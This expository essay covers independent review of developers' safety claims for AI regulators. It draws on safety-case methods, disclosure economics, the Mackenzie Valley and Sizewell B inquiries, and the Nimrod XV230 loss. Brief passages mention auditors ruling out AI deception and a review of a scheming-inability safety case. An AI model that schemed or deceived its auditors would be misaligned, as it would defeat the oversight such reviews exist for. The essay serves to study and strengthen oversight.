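# Independent experts and company explanations in public hearings and regulatory review of AI

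## Why a regulator cannot simply take the developer's word

In an outside review of safety claims, people who do not work for a technology's developer check what it tells the authorities and the public about that technology. The developer is the organisation that builds or proposes the technology, and a reviewer counts as outside even if the developer pays for the work. Such reviews take place at public inquiries into power stations and pipelines, in aircraft certification, in courtrooms, before legislative committees and, in the past few years, at companies that build artificial intelligence (AI). Arrangements vary, with some regulators employing their own engineers, others letting the manufacturer's staff approve parts of a design, and some AI companies inviting reviewers they choose themselves.

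An AI developer knows its system best because it did the design work, ran the tests and recorded what went wrong. It also benefits if the regulator approves the system. Its engineers may sincerely believe in a design they have spent years on and still be mistaken. A regulator who hears only from them has no good way to tell whether the developer's claims are honest or correct.

### Why the developer has to explain anyway

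Regulators in energy, petrochemicals and transport ordinarily used to judge safety by fixed rules, such as a required wall thickness or an approved type of valve, rather than by the developer's account, according to Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) in *Safety cases for frontier AI*. After a run of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that such rules did not push developers to examine the safety of their systems as a whole. Writing the rules also requires knowing what tends to fail. For frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, no such body of knowledge existed when Buhl and colleagues wrote, and they held that nobody yet knew how to reliably assure the safety of much more dangerous systems. The developer has the expertise, so it must explain why its system is safe, and somebody else must check the explanation.

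Checking a developer's claims is slow and expensive. The reviewer has to learn in weeks a system that took years to build, and the developer may have to wait. Few people can do the work, and Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that a single auditing organisation may lack the range of skills needed, from testing models to judging a company's security, and have to bring in others. The information reviewers most need, such as how the company trained a model and how it guards against theft, would also be useful to a rival or a thief. Brundage and colleagues accept that companies have legitimate reasons to keep much of this confidential, and suggest showing the most sensitive material to only part of the reviewing team, on the company's premises, under a strict non-disclosure agreement. One check is also not enough, because companies keep changing their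 models and the software around them, and an accurate conclusion may become misleading within days or weeks.

### What a safety case is

In industries such as nuclear power, developers usually explain themselves through a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Buhl and colleagues divide it into scope (the conditions under which it holds), objectives (what "safe enough" means), arguments and evidence. The developer bears the burden of proof, since the reader assumes the system is unsafe until convinced otherwise. Normally the developer writes the case, someone reviews it, and a regulator or board of directors decides. Sometimes one body both reviews and decides.

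In a hypothetical case, a firm wants to run a driverless shuttle on a hospital's paths, in dry weather, at no more than 20 kilometres an hour.

- Claim: the shuttle will stop before it reaches a person standing 15 metres ahead.
- Argument: the sensors recognise a person at 15 metres, and the shuttle needs less than 8 metres to stop, so it stops with about 7 metres to spare.
- Evidence: in 4,000 trials the sensors picked out a dummy at 15 metres every time. In 200 braking tests from full speed, the longest stop took 7.6 metres.

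A hospital manager who reads this sees two sets of tests, both passed, and a margin of nearly half the distance. An engineer who has worked on such vehicles asks where the testers started measuring the 7.6 metres. If they measured from the moment the brakes engaged, they left out the time the software takes to decide that the shape ahead is a person. Suppose that takes a second and a half. At 20 kilometres an hour the shuttle covers 5.6 metres a second, so it rolls 8.3 metres before it starts to brake and needs 15.9 metres in all. It would still be moving when it reached the person. Every figure in the case is true, but the claim does not follow from them, and a reader who cannot follow the reasoning will not notice. Some methods of writing safety cases, such as Assurance 2.0, include a deliberate search for such doubts.

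Buhl and colleagues sketch a similar case for an AI model. The objective is that the yearly chance of the model causing an event with a thousand or more deaths stays below one in ten million. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried, and the evidence is mostly tests for dangerous abilities. The weak step is inferring that the model cannot do something because testers did not get it to. The sketch allows a margin for a year of improvements in prompting and tools, but whether that margin is wide enough is a question for specialists in drawing abilities out of models.

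Critics have long argued that safety cases give false assurance because they are hard to write adequately and hard to review. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence of how well safety cases work, but report that most practitioners consider them effective.

The shuttle example also shows that a reviewer needs competence to find the gap and independence to report it, two qualities that discussions of "independent experts" tend to blur. The firm's own brake engineer may know all about the second and a half, but she answers to a manager who wants the contract. The hospital manager has no such tie but would not find the problem in a month of reading. Brundage and colleagues ask for both qualities in an auditor, and want cooling-off periods for people who move from the industry to audit work or back. In a young field, the people who understand the systems have often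 worked for the companies that build them, or may hope to.

### When to trust an interested party's facts

Economists have studied the same problem between sellers and buyers. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom, 2008) describes a furnace salesman whose chart shows one model costing less over its lifetime than some competing models. Even if the chart is accurate, the buyer may wonder what the salesman left off it.

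On one line of reasoning, a regulator need not worry about what a developer withholds, provided she can verify what he shows her. *Hotelling Lectures* (Lipman, 2023) traces this argument to papers that Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom published in 1981. Suppose a used furnace is equally likely to be worth 0, 100, 200, 300 or 400 dollars, and the seller has a certificate stating its true value. He can show or withhold the certificate, but he cannot forge it. The buyer pays what she expects the furnace to be worth.

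If all sellers kept quiet, the buyer would pay the average, 200 dollars. But a seller with a furnace worth 300 or 400 would do better to show his certificate. The remaining silent sellers have furnaces worth 0, 100 or 200, and a buyer who realizes this offers them 100. The seller with the 200-dollar furnace then shows his certificate. The average among the silent sellers falls to 50, so the seller with the 100-dollar furnace shows his, and only the seller whose furnace is worth nothing stays silent. The buyer ends up fully informed, although she has tested nothing herself and the sellers cared only about the price. Economists call this unravelling.

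Milgrom and Roberts (1986), in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, set out what this requires of the buyer. She must be strategically sophisticated, which here means reading silence as bad news, and well informed about the relevant facts and the seller's aims. If she is both, one interested party may be enough to inform her. If she is not, competition between interested parties will not generally make up for it, unless their interests are sufficiently opposed or the decision-maker is trying to advance their welfare. In other cases, she needs both rival informants and her own scepticism.

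### The buyer who does not know what to ask

The condition about the relevant facts is the most likely to fail with a new technology. In the furnace example, the heat exchanger, the metal wall that keeps exhaust gas out of the air of the house, can also crack, and a repair costs 250 dollars. The seller has an inspection report on the heat exchanger but shows only the certificate for 400. A buyer who knows about cracked heat exchangers notices the omission, assumes the worst and offers 150, while a buyer who has never heard of them pays 400. She is as skeptical as before, but she cannot be suspicious about a missing report when she does not know that such reports exist. A seller whose heat exchanger is sound has no reason to tell her about them either, because she already pays him the full price and talk of cracks could only make her nervous.

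Aviad Heifetz, Martin Meier and Burkhard Schipper have shown in general terms that unravelling breaks down in this way. Francetich and Schipper (2025), in *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness*, apply the idea to procurement, using the example of a government that orders a novel weapon system and cannot imagine everything that affects the contractor's costs. In their model, if the buyer overlooks only the possibility of higher costs, every contractor who has those costs wants to tell her, since otherwise he would get no acceptable contract. If she overlooks only the possibility of lower costs, nobody tells her, because that would bring the price down. The delay in the shuttle's software is a similar fact for a safety regulator, since the developer has no incentive to reveal it.

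Someone with the opposite interest can supply what an interested party leaves out. Lipman gives the example of two lawyers, one of whom wants a judge to award large damages and the other small. The first names a figure, and the second may then present one piece of evidence to refute it. Because the second could refute any false figure, the first names the true one, and the judge awards the right amount without knowing what range of damages was possible. This works because the opposing lawyer has the evidence. At a public hearing, the opponent is often an intervenor, a person or group admitted to argue and bring evidence alongside the applicant and the regulator. Intervenors seldom have the developer's test records, and many could not afford an engineer to read them.

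Even a regulator who knows what to ask can go wrong. A regulator usually says yes or no rather than haggling over a price as a buyer does, and Lipman shows that this can stop the unravelling altogether. Suppose an inspector will pass any furnace worth more than 150 dollars. If the average furnace is worth 200, the inspector may reasonably pass a seller who shows him nothing, so even the owner of the best furnace has no reason to produce a certificate. The same facts allow another stable outcome, in which the inspector fails every seller who does not prove that the furnace is good enough. The safety-case convention that a system is unsafe until the developer shows otherwise amounts to choosing this stricter outcome.

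The regulator may also be unsure whether the developer ever ran the test. Lipman discusses a 1985 model by Ronald Dye in which the seller has evidence only some of the time. Suppose each furnace seller has an even chance of holding a certificate, and the buyer again names a price. Sellers with certificates for 200 or more show them. Those with certificates for 0 or 100 pretend to have none. The buyer's best estimate for an uncertified furnace is then about 157 dollars, so a seller can get that much for a worthless one. If every developer must run the test and hand over the result, those with bad results can no longer pretend to have none.

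Real people are less wary than these models require. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports a laboratory game in which senders disclosed good news and withheld bad news, and many receivers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they had repeated feedback. In the experiment in *Complex Disclosure* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2018), a sender saw a whole number from 1 to 10 and had to report it truthfully, but could present it as one figure or as up to twenty figures that added up to it. Senders did better the higher the receiver guessed. They chose a long sum over a short one more than half the time, and tended to use the longest sums when the number was low. Although adding twenty numbers is much easier than reading a reactor's safety file, receivers guessed too high on low and middling numbers, even after many rounds of feedback. The 2018 version concludes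 that receivers knew senders used long sums to hide bad news but overestimated their own arithmetic. The later journal version is more cautious: either overconfidence or naivety about the senders' motives could explain the mistakes.

Buyers of AI often cannot verify even what the seller shows them. *When Life Gives You AI* (2026) notes that suppliers can advertise the benchmarks on which they do well and under-report limitations. Even an honest test result may not describe the product on sale. *Silent Updates* (2026) compared nine AI providers and found that public documentation and ordinary customer access were generally not enough to confirm that a company was serving customers the same model it had evaluated.

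### Too much information

A company can keep a regulator from understanding an issue by supplying too many facts as well as by withholding them. Wagner (2010), in *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, uses the term information capture for the control a party gains over a regulator's decision through the volume and complexity of the information it supplies. A US agency writing a rule must consider all the comments it receives, and nothing limits their length or makes the sender bear the burden of reading them, whereas appeal courts cap the pages of a brief. Wagner calls this absence of limits filter failure. A well-funded party can keep sending memoranda, petitions and threats of litigation until its opponents give up, whether or not it persuades them. Public-interest groups, which must justify their spending to donors, find the dispute increasingly hard to follow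 or explain and drop out, so the agency hears from only one side. Older theories of capture involved officials whom an industry had won over with contributions or the promise of a job. Wagner's mechanism works even on officials who are determined to resist, and it can work even when the dominant party does not intend to overwhelm anyone. Her account begins with pollution and toxics rules at the Environmental Protection Agency, so how far it holds elsewhere needs testing, and researchers have since tested it on the comments that US agencies received on AI.

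### Five questions about any review

A regulator in this position needs help from someone who knows what to ask, can get the answers and has no reason to keep quiet about them. Whether an arrangement provides such a person depends largely on five questions.

A regulator needs to know who chose the reviewers and who paid them. A developer with a free choice can look for a lenient reviewer, and Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to prevent this. A paid reviewer who hopes for next year's contract has a motive to be gentle, though an unpaid one may not have time to do the job.

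Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor must take on trust from the company. In January 2026 they judged that the top two levels were not yet feasible. An auditor could rule out serious deception only at the highest level.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper about reviewers who work inside AI companies, describes options for what these reviewers could publish, from nothing to detailed or continuing reports. Companies are more willing to let reviewers in if the findings stay secret, but then outsiders cannot judge the review, and there is no public pressure to fix the problems it found. A middle option gives the developer a limited time to correct factual errors and ask for sensitive passages to be removed before publication, while the reviewer keeps editorial control.

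The value of independent review also depends on whether anyone has to act on the findings. An engineer who spots the missing second and a half protects nobody on the hospital path if the firm can ignore her report and start the service on Monday.

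## Paying for objectors' experts at the Mackenzie Valley and Sizewell B inquiries

At the 1974–1977 inquiry into a gas pipeline through the Mackenzie Valley, the Canadian government paid for objectors to prepare cases and call experts they could not otherwise afford. The British government refused to fund objectors at the Sizewell B nuclear reactor inquiry, which opened in 1983.

### Money and documents in the Mackenzie Valley

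Canadian Arctic Gas Pipeline, a consortium known as Arctic Gas, wanted to bring gas from Alaska and the Mackenzie Delta to southern markets through a buried 48-inch pipe. The Canadian part would have cost about $8 billion. In March 1974 the federal government appointed Thomas Berger, a judge from British Columbia, to report on the pipeline's social, environmental and economic effects. A rival company, Foothills Pipe Lines, joined the hearings with a smaller proposal.

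Berger heard evidence from 3 March 1975 to 19 November 1976. Some 300 experts testified at formal sessions in Yellowknife, where the lawyers for every participant could cross-examine them. He also visited 35 northern communities, where almost a thousand people spoke, often in their own languages. To avoid frightening these speakers off, he let the companies reply to mistaken statements with a presentation rather than through cross-examination by lawyers.

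Early meetings had convinced Berger that Indigenous organisations, environmental groups, northern towns and local businesses could not participate effectively without funding. On his recommendation, the government gave them $1,773,918 (Berger 1977, *Synopsis of Volume Two*). The oil and gas industry estimated that it had spent about $50 million on pipeline studies. *Berger Inquiry*, a page on the University of British Columbia's Indigenous Foundations site, describes this as the first time that environmental and Aboriginal organisations had received money to present their own expert witnesses.

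To get a grant, a group had to show that it represented a distinct interest the inquiry needed to hear separately, that it had a record of commitment to that interest, that it could not afford to take part without funding, and that it had a clear plan for the money. It could then spend the grant as it liked, provided it accounted for the money. Berger reasoned that objectors could not be independent if the government or the inquiry decided which evidence they should buy.

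Even with funding, the groups would not have known which questions to ask. Berger therefore ordered every main participant to list all the studies and reports it held that were relevant to the inquiry, and any other participant could then demand a copy. Arctic Gas objected and offered instead to list, as each of its witnesses came up, only the studies related to that witness's evidence. Berger refused, because the company could then have hidden a damaging study by not calling the witness who knew about it. Under his order, participants could find out about studies they would not have known to ask for. He had the power to issue subpoenas, but nobody had to ask for one.

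Before the formal hearings began, a government team of public servants and consultants had also spent eight months reviewing the 32 volumes that Arctic Gas had filed. In November 1974, the team reported that the application gave "frequent assurances" where it should have given specifics. Its members then had to testify and face cross-examination like everyone else.

### The dispute over frost heave

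Much of the engineering argument concerned frost heave (Berger, 1977, *Northern Frontier, Northern Homeland*). Compressors heat the gas they push through a pipe, and a warm pipe buried in permafrost thaws the ground around it. Arctic Gas planned to avoid this by chilling the gas below freezing. But about 550 miles of the route crossed a zone where permafrost alternates with unfrozen ground, which a chilled pipe would freeze. Water expands by about a tenth when it freezes. In silt and clay, more water also moves towards the frozen soil and forms layers of ice, which lift the pipe. If the ice lifted one stretch much further than the next, the pipe could buckle or burst. Highway engineers knew about frost that forms each winter and melts in spring, but had no experience of frost that would keep growing for years.

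Arctic Gas proposed to hold the pipe down with weight, by burying it deeply or heaping a berm of earth over it. The weight needed depended on the pressure at which the ice would stop growing, which the company's engineers had measured in tests. In the spring of 1975 a panel of its experts told Berger that they fully understood the problem and had complete confidence in their solution.

Peter Williams of Carleton University disputed both the theory and the experiments. He testified that stopping the heaving would take more pressure than Arctic Gas had stated, and that the pipe might bend beyond the company's own limit. Ken Adam, an engineer appearing for the Environment Protection Board, also disagreed with the panel. Arctic Gas brought in a second panel to rebut Williams, but he stood by his evidence.

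In October 1976, a few weeks before the hearings closed, Arctic Gas told the inquiry that its test apparatus had been malfunctioning. A laboratory of the federal National Research Council had discovered the fault. The true pressures were higher than the recorded ones, as Williams had said. In March 1976 the company had planned to bury the pipe 10 feet below the bottom of Shallow Bay, a four-mile water crossing in the Mackenzie Delta. By June it thought it needed 35 feet, and after the discovery it was no longer sure that burial would work there at all. In February 1977 it conceded to the National Energy Board, the federal regulator, that in virtually all the soils concerned it could not bury the pipe deeply enough or build a berm high enough. It now proposed insulation and heating cables.

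The company's lawyers argued that the inquiry could not make a specific finding on frost heave. Berger agreed, but concluded that if he could not say the plan was sound, the government should not give the pipeline unqualified approval or financial guarantees until the matter was resolved. He said he could not make a finding because most of the relevant expertise belonged to the industry and its consultants, and wrote that government "cannot rely solely on industry's ability to judge its own case".

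Cross-examination, which the inquiry had borrowed from the courts, showed Berger that a confident panel was relying on a contested theory. It also put a specific, checkable prediction on the record more than a year before the company gave way. But it could not show that an instrument was reading too low, because everyone in the room was arguing from the same readings, and somebody had to examine the equipment to find the error.

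Public money for objectors did not pay for this challenge either. The inquiry's own lawyer, Ian Scott, called Williams as a witness. The groups that preceded Arctic Gas and Foothills had set up the Environment Protection Board and given it $3.5 million. They did not interfere with its work, and it published a report that criticised the Arctic Gas proposal in many respects. Foothills had its own engineers and attacked Arctic Gas's plan to rely on roads of packed snow. But Foothills, like Arctic Gas, intended to bury a chilled pipe, so it had little reason to argue that the method might fail.

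The groups with public funding influenced the inquiry on other subjects. The anthropologist Michael Asch presented evidence for the Indian Brotherhood of the Northwest Territories on how the Slavey people used the land, and Hugh Brody wrote papers on alcohol and industrial development for the Committee for Original Peoples Entitlement, which represented Inuit of the western Arctic. These subjects were central to Berger's recommendation that no pipeline be built in the Mackenzie Valley for ten years, so that the government could settle Indigenous land claims first. He also advised against ever building one across the northern Yukon, largely to protect a caribou herd. He observed that the inquiry had independent knowledge of biology, from federal research, but not of engineering.

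The National Energy Board and the government both rejected the Arctic Gas proposal in 1977. But Abele, in *The Immediate and Lasting Impact of the Inquiry*, thinks it unlikely that Berger's reasoning stopped the pipeline, because changes in the energy market soon made it unattractive. The inquiry may have delayed a decision long enough for that to happen. Three years after Berger's report, the cabinet approved an oil pipeline through some of the same Dene territory. Loo (2025), in *The Origins and Legacy of the Mackenzie Valley Pipeline Inquiry*, sees the inquiry as a strategic move by a federal government that wanted to keep control of northern development as activism grew.

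### Sizewell B without funding

The Central Electricity Generating Board (CEGB), which ran the power stations of England and Wales, wanted to build Britain's first pressurised water reactor at Sizewell, on the Suffolk coast. The objectors asked for public money in advance, and the county council's policy committee supported them. According to Hansard (1982), the record of parliamentary debates, the junior energy minister John Moore replied that it would not be appropriate for the government to fund objectors. Sir Frank Layfield, the barrister the government had appointed to run the inquiry, forwarded their arguments to the energy secretary, Nigel Lawson, who turned the objectors down (Hansard, *Sizewell reactor inquiry*).

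According to The National Archives' *Sizewell B Inquiry*, the hearings took 340 days between 11 January 1983 and 7 March 1985. Kay (2001), in *Meeting of closed minds*, counts 195 witnesses and more than 4,000 letters of objection. By March 1986 the inquiry had cost the Department of Energy about £890,000, and the CEGB had agreed to cover about £2.3 million more. The minister who gave these figures in Hansard (1986) said that the parties' spending on their own cases was a matter for them. The Nuclear Installations Inspectorate, which licensed reactors, was still assessing the design while the inquiry sat, so objectors had to question a safety case on which the regulator had not reached its final view. Berger's participants, by contrast, had the government reviewers' report before the first expert testified.

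One of the main disputes was whether the reactor would produce cheaper electricity than the alternatives, as the CEGB argued. The CEGB based this conclusion on forecasts made with its own model. One of its witnesses distinguished "open expertise", on which others might have something to say, from "closed expertise", on which only the CEGB was competent to speak. Kay, an economist, argues that the CEGB intended to set the terms of the inquiry with its model and succeeded, and that the model's projections in the key areas were wholly unrealistic. Layfield concluded that the expected economic benefits justified the risks, and recommended that the government allow the reactor. Kay believes this was the wrong answer, but he was writing some fourteen years after the report, and an objector's economist in 1983 could not have known future costs either. She might have shown how much the result changed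 when the forecasts did, but she would have needed the model and time to work on it.

Layfield listened to the objectors. The Spectator's *Decide for Sizewell* (1987) doubted that his report, of some 3,000 pages, left out any reasonable objection from the 16 million words of oral evidence. But a complete record does not make up for missing expertise, because an objection that nobody could afford to back with calculations appears next to a developer's answer that has them. The CEGB's leading witness, John Baker, called its opponents a "protest industry" that took its caravan from one major inquiry to the next, and Kay thinks he was not far wrong.

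### Engineers on the bench

A hearing can also gain expertise by appointing expert judges. In the United States, the Atomic Safety and Licensing Board hears disputes over nuclear licences within the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Its boards usually consist of a lawyer, who presides, and two scientific or technical experts, for example in nuclear engineering. These experts can follow an argument about reactor physics without needing a lawyer to draw it out of a witness, and they are less likely to accept a poor answer because the witness sounds confident.

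The judges, though, decide specific complaints, called contentions, from people affected by a licence, rather than searching the whole design for faults. A contention needs facts or expert opinion to support it. The objectors must find the flaw and pay for the expert, and in 1992 Congress barred the commission from covering their costs. An engineer in Berger's place might have seen the strength of Williams's argument sooner than a lawyer could, but would have had the same faulty measurements.

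### The case against paying objectors

Opponents of funding object to the expense. The Mackenzie Valley grants made up more than a third of the roughly $4.9 million in public money that the inquiry had cost by the spring of 1977, but about 0.02 per cent of the project's Canadian construction cost. Berger defended the grants by pointing to the construction cost and to the companies' spending on their own evidence. A government that does not want taxpayers to pay can charge the developer, as the British government did for most of the cost of running the Sizewell inquiry.

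Delay is a more serious worry, since people with money for experts will use hearing time. In Hansard's *Sizewell inquiry*, a Conservative MP, David Heathcoat-Amory, complained that the inquiry had strayed beyond planning into policy that Parliament should settle, and wanted quicker and cheaper procedures. But the objectors at Sizewell had no public funding, and their inquiry lasted about five months longer than Berger's. The projects were too different for this comparison to prove much about how funding affects length, but it doesn't support the claim that refusing funding saves time. Objectors also didn't cause the main technical delay in Canada. Arctic Gas insisted in March 1974 that it needed its right-of-way within the year, but three years later it was still redesigning the pipe.

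The hardest objection to this funding concerns who chooses the recipients. A government can favour mild critics when it decides whom to pay, and it may itself support the project. Berger published criteria and left the groups alone once they had the money, but he still decided who met the criteria. West Coast Environmental Law (2023), a legal charity in British Columbia, quotes a recommendation that the money come from an independent, visibly objective source and be allocated by need. This would take the choice away from the interested parties, though the independent source would still have to decide whom to fund.

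### Where funding survives

According to Abele, later environmental assessments in Canada adopted practices from Berger's inquiry, including the funding of intervenors. Ian Scott, who had called Williams as a witness, became attorney general of Ontario and introduced the Intervenor Funding Project Act of 1988. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Environmental rights now* describes it as a three-year pilot that gave citizens' groups money for lawyers and experts before a hearing began. The province extended it, then let it lapse in 1996. Valiante and Bogart (1994), two law professors who had evaluated the Act for the province, quote a local group's description of the people it was meant to help as volunteers "working out of their kitchens".

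Canada's federal nuclear regulator, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission (CNSC), has been able to fund participants since 2010, according to its *Participant Funding Program Evaluation Final Report*. The National Energy Board offered $1.5 million for its hearing on expanding the Trans Mountain oil pipeline. Within a year it had allotted about $2.4 million, with 250 intervenors yet to apply, and it enlarged the fund, according to the board's *Allocation of Funds for Participation in the Public Hearing*. The 2019 law that replaced the board with the Canada Energy Regulator requires the new body to run a funding programme too.

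Such funding may not be enough to pay for real scrutiny. When a new group of companies revived the Mackenzie gas project, the government offered interveners C$1.5 million in three phases. In Petroleum News' *Interveners unhappy with Mackenzie funding*, a critic called this too little for a review of thousands of pages of technical material. Participants in Berger's inquiry in the 1970s had received more than that, even without adjusting for inflation.

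In Britain, the argument over funding continued after the energy secretary's refusal. O'Riordan, Kemp and Purdue (1988) discussed it in *Funding*, a chapter of their book on Sizewell B, and The Independent reported on the book under the headline *Government should pay inquiry objectors* (1988). The planning system has since become much faster. Five inspectors examined the plan for Sizewell C, the next reactor on the site, between April and October 2021, according to the High Court's judgment in *Together Against Sizewell C Limited v Secretary of State* (2023). The group that brought that case still had to raise money from the public for its experts and lawyers. The donations listed on Together Against Sizewell C's page *Save Suffolk's Heritage Coast & Wildlife Sites* include one of £10 and one of £35.

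## The Nimrod safety case and the independent adviser who did not check it

Unlike the objectors at Sizewell, Britain's Ministry of Defence (MoD) could afford experts to check a developer's work. When it commissioned a safety case for its ageing Nimrod aircraft, it also engaged the defence technology company QinetiQ as an independent adviser. QinetiQ approved the work without reading the reports. In September 2006 one of the aircraft, XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard.

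The defence secretary asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, to investigate, and two years later he published *The Nimrod Review* (2009). Hugh Pennington points out in *Normalisation of Deviance* that Haddon-Cave had no statutory powers, worked in ministry premises and borrowed some staff from the ministry. Pennington still thought the Review's conclusions, and its naming of the people at fault, left no doubt about its independence. Haddon-Cave criticised ten individuals, according to *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities*, a Human Factors 101 article by a safety specialist who met him during the inquiry.

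### Fuel next to a hot pipe

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the Comet airliner, and XV230 was the first to enter service, in 1969. *Leadership & Culture, Principles & Professionalism, Simplicity & Safety* (Haddon-Cave, 2013) describes its last flight. Within 90 seconds of finishing mid-air refuelling, the crew received two warnings almost together, one of fire in the bomb bay and one of smoke or hydraulic mist further back. The pilots turned towards Kandahar. Six minutes after the first warning, a Harrier pilot saw the aircraft explode at about 3,000 feet. The fire had started in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and that had no automatic fire suppression.

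Most of the wreckage disappeared before anyone could examine it, so a Royal Air Force (RAF) board of inquiry worked from photographs and recording equipment. The board concluded that fuel had probably collected in a compartment beside one of the tanks and ignited on a duct carrying hot air from the engines. Haddon-Cave agreed, and thought the fuel had most likely overflowed during refuelling.

Engineers had brought fuel and heat together in three stages. Hawker Siddeley fitted the first hot duct in about 1969. British Aerospace added an air-conditioning pack with its own hot duct in about 1979 and a permanent system for mid-air refuelling in about 1989. The hot ducts reached about 400 degrees.

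### Hazard H73

BAE Systems started work on the Nimrod safety case in 2001, before new regulations in September 2002 required safety cases for military aircraft. The company was the successor to both manufacturers, so it was looking for faults in its own predecessors' designs. The executive summary of the Review, reproduced in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, describes three phases. BAE Systems carried out the first two. The ministry's Nimrod Integrated Project Team, which managed support for the fleet, carried out the third, deciding what to do about the remaining risks. QinetiQ was to advise throughout.

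BAE Systems listed the hot duct as Hazard H73 but did not assess it properly. It left H73 "Open", meaning unresolved, and "Unclassified", meaning that nobody had rated the risk. Across the safety case, 40 per cent of the hazards were open and 30 per cent unclassified, and some, like H73, were both. Many of these entries had only a vague recommendation for further work.

BAE Systems handed over its work at a series of meetings in 2004. Haddon-Cave found that the company gave the project team and QinetiQ the misleading impression that it had finished the task, and deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open or unclassified. QinetiQ had sent an inadequately briefed representative to the most important meeting, and its staff asked no intelligent questions. The project team did not read the reports carefully. QinetiQ then signed off the work, contrary to the relevant regulations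 and standards. In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that the sign-off took place during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon.

The project team had to rate the hazards that BAE Systems had left unrated, and it classed H73 as "Tolerable". George Baber, who led the team, later told the coroner's inquest that an explosion in the compartment had been graded as improbable at a meeting in August 2004. In November 2004, a hot-air duct ruptured on another Nimrod, XV227. According to Human Factors 101, nobody considered what this meant for the rest of the fleet or for the safety case, which was still unfinished.

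The work ended in March 2005 after nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to figures Pennington quotes. The finished document did not address the lack of fire suppression around the duct. XV230 caught fire about eighteen months later.

Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have prevented the accident. Nobody can be sure what the MoD would have done with a better document, especially while it was cutting costs. But a remedy was available, since the MoD stopped refuelling Nimrods in mid-air after the accident. Spotting the problem would have taken far less expertise than the frost-heave dispute in Canada, where someone had to discover a fault in a test apparatus. A careful reader who knew nothing about fuel systems could have asked why so many entries in the reports were unfinished.

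### Why the adviser approved the work

QinetiQ worked for the ministry, so it had no contract with BAE Systems to protect. It could also have read the reports, which objectors at a public hearing often struggle to obtain. But QinetiQ never clarified its role, and the project team never properly appointed an independent safety adviser to audit the safety case, although the team's own procedures called for careful management of the work. If the contract had required QinetiQ to comment in writing on every open hazard before signing, it could hardly have signed without opening the reports.

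QinetiQ's customer also wanted the job finished. Haddon-Cave observed that safety cases written mainly for compliance tended to reach the conclusion the customer or designer wanted, that the aircraft was safe. An adviser independent of the manufacturer can still be reluctant to disappoint its client. But the Review offers little direct evidence that the ministry pressed QinetiQ to approve the safety case, and it describes the company's approach as "fundamentally lax and compliant".

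The evidence on money and time mostly concerns the ministry. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, the Review's chapter on 1998 to 2006, describes a target to cut the output costs of the ministry's logistics organisation by 20 per cent in about five years. The wars in Afghanistan and Iraq increased the demands on the Nimrods, and delays to their replacement kept them flying past their planned retirement. The project team had a relatively junior person manage the safety case without adequate supervision. Baber said he felt "abandoned" when the ministry removed a tier of senior officers above him. Haddon-Cave thought these pressures partly explained the personal failures in the team but did not excuse them.

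In July 1998, a team from the RAF's Inspectorate of Flight Safety warned the ministry that the Nimrod force had too few people and that their experience was declining, and called for closer attention to airworthiness. Its concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment". The team had done its job, but nobody had to act on its findings. The inspectorate later disappeared in the reorganisations.

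Haddon-Cave also blamed a culture in the ministry that rewarded conformity over awkward questions, and wrote that the project team had "outsourced its thinking". The project team could take comfort from having an independent adviser, the adviser from having a report by the aircraft's manufacturer, and the manufacturer from knowing that its customer was about to rate the remaining risks.

Behind all this was a widespread belief that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. This record was weaker evidence than it seemed. For about the first 20 of those years, the aircraft did not have the permanent refuelling system, the most likely source of the fuel. The aircraft were also now older and more heavily used, and people had come to see the fuel leaks of the 1970s and 1980s as normal. An accident that needs a leak and a hot surface in the same place at the same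 moment may not happen for decades, however bad the design.

### Safety cases as paperwork

Haddon-Cave thought that military safety cases in general, not only the Nimrod's, had produced a culture of "paper safety". They were long and obscure, often because consultants wanted a document with enough "thud factor" when it landed on a desk to justify their invoices. Minor hazards got as much space as catastrophic ones. Some of the consultants had never seen the equipment, while the people who flew and repaired it contributed little. At RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, no operators or engineers had helped with the safety case, and very few knew it existed.

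For older aircraft, the authors mostly retrieved design documents from decades earlier, which described the aircraft as built and left out wear and deterioration. They set out to show that the aircraft was safe, so they collected reasons for thinking so. A reviewer can correct for this by looking for reasons the system is unsafe. The reviewers in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) did this when they tried to show that an AI system was not safe to deploy.

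Audits did little to help because auditors checked whether the authors had followed the procedure, not whether the argument was sound. Once approved, the document often went unused, so it could not help anyone notice a new hazard such as the ruptured duct on XV227.

Many of these complaints were old. Lord Cullen, the judge who investigated the 1999 Ladbroke Grove rail crash in London, had heard that outside consultants wrote railway safety cases, that operators produced them to satisfy regulations, and that auditors followed paper trails. Tim Kelly, a safety engineer at the University of York, described similar problems. One was the apologetic safety case, which explains away a design flaw because a redesign would cost too much. Another was a lack of people skilled at attacking a safety argument, even where there were people skilled at building one. Kelly also warned that elaborate charts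 of claims and evidence give readers too much confidence because they are so complex. Haddon-Cave had seen some that were yards long.

QinetiQ and the ministry barely tried to follow the safety case, and they treated the existence of a large document as evidence that someone had done the analysis. This differs from the rule-making disputes that Wagner described, in which a well-funded party uses the volume of material to wear down opponents who are trying to follow it.

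### What Haddon-Cave recommended

Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but change their purpose and who wrote them. The armed services or their regulator would write them instead of industry, with a major role for the people who flew and maintained the aircraft. Each type of aircraft would have one case, backed by a single register of risks. The cases would be succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and light on paperwork.

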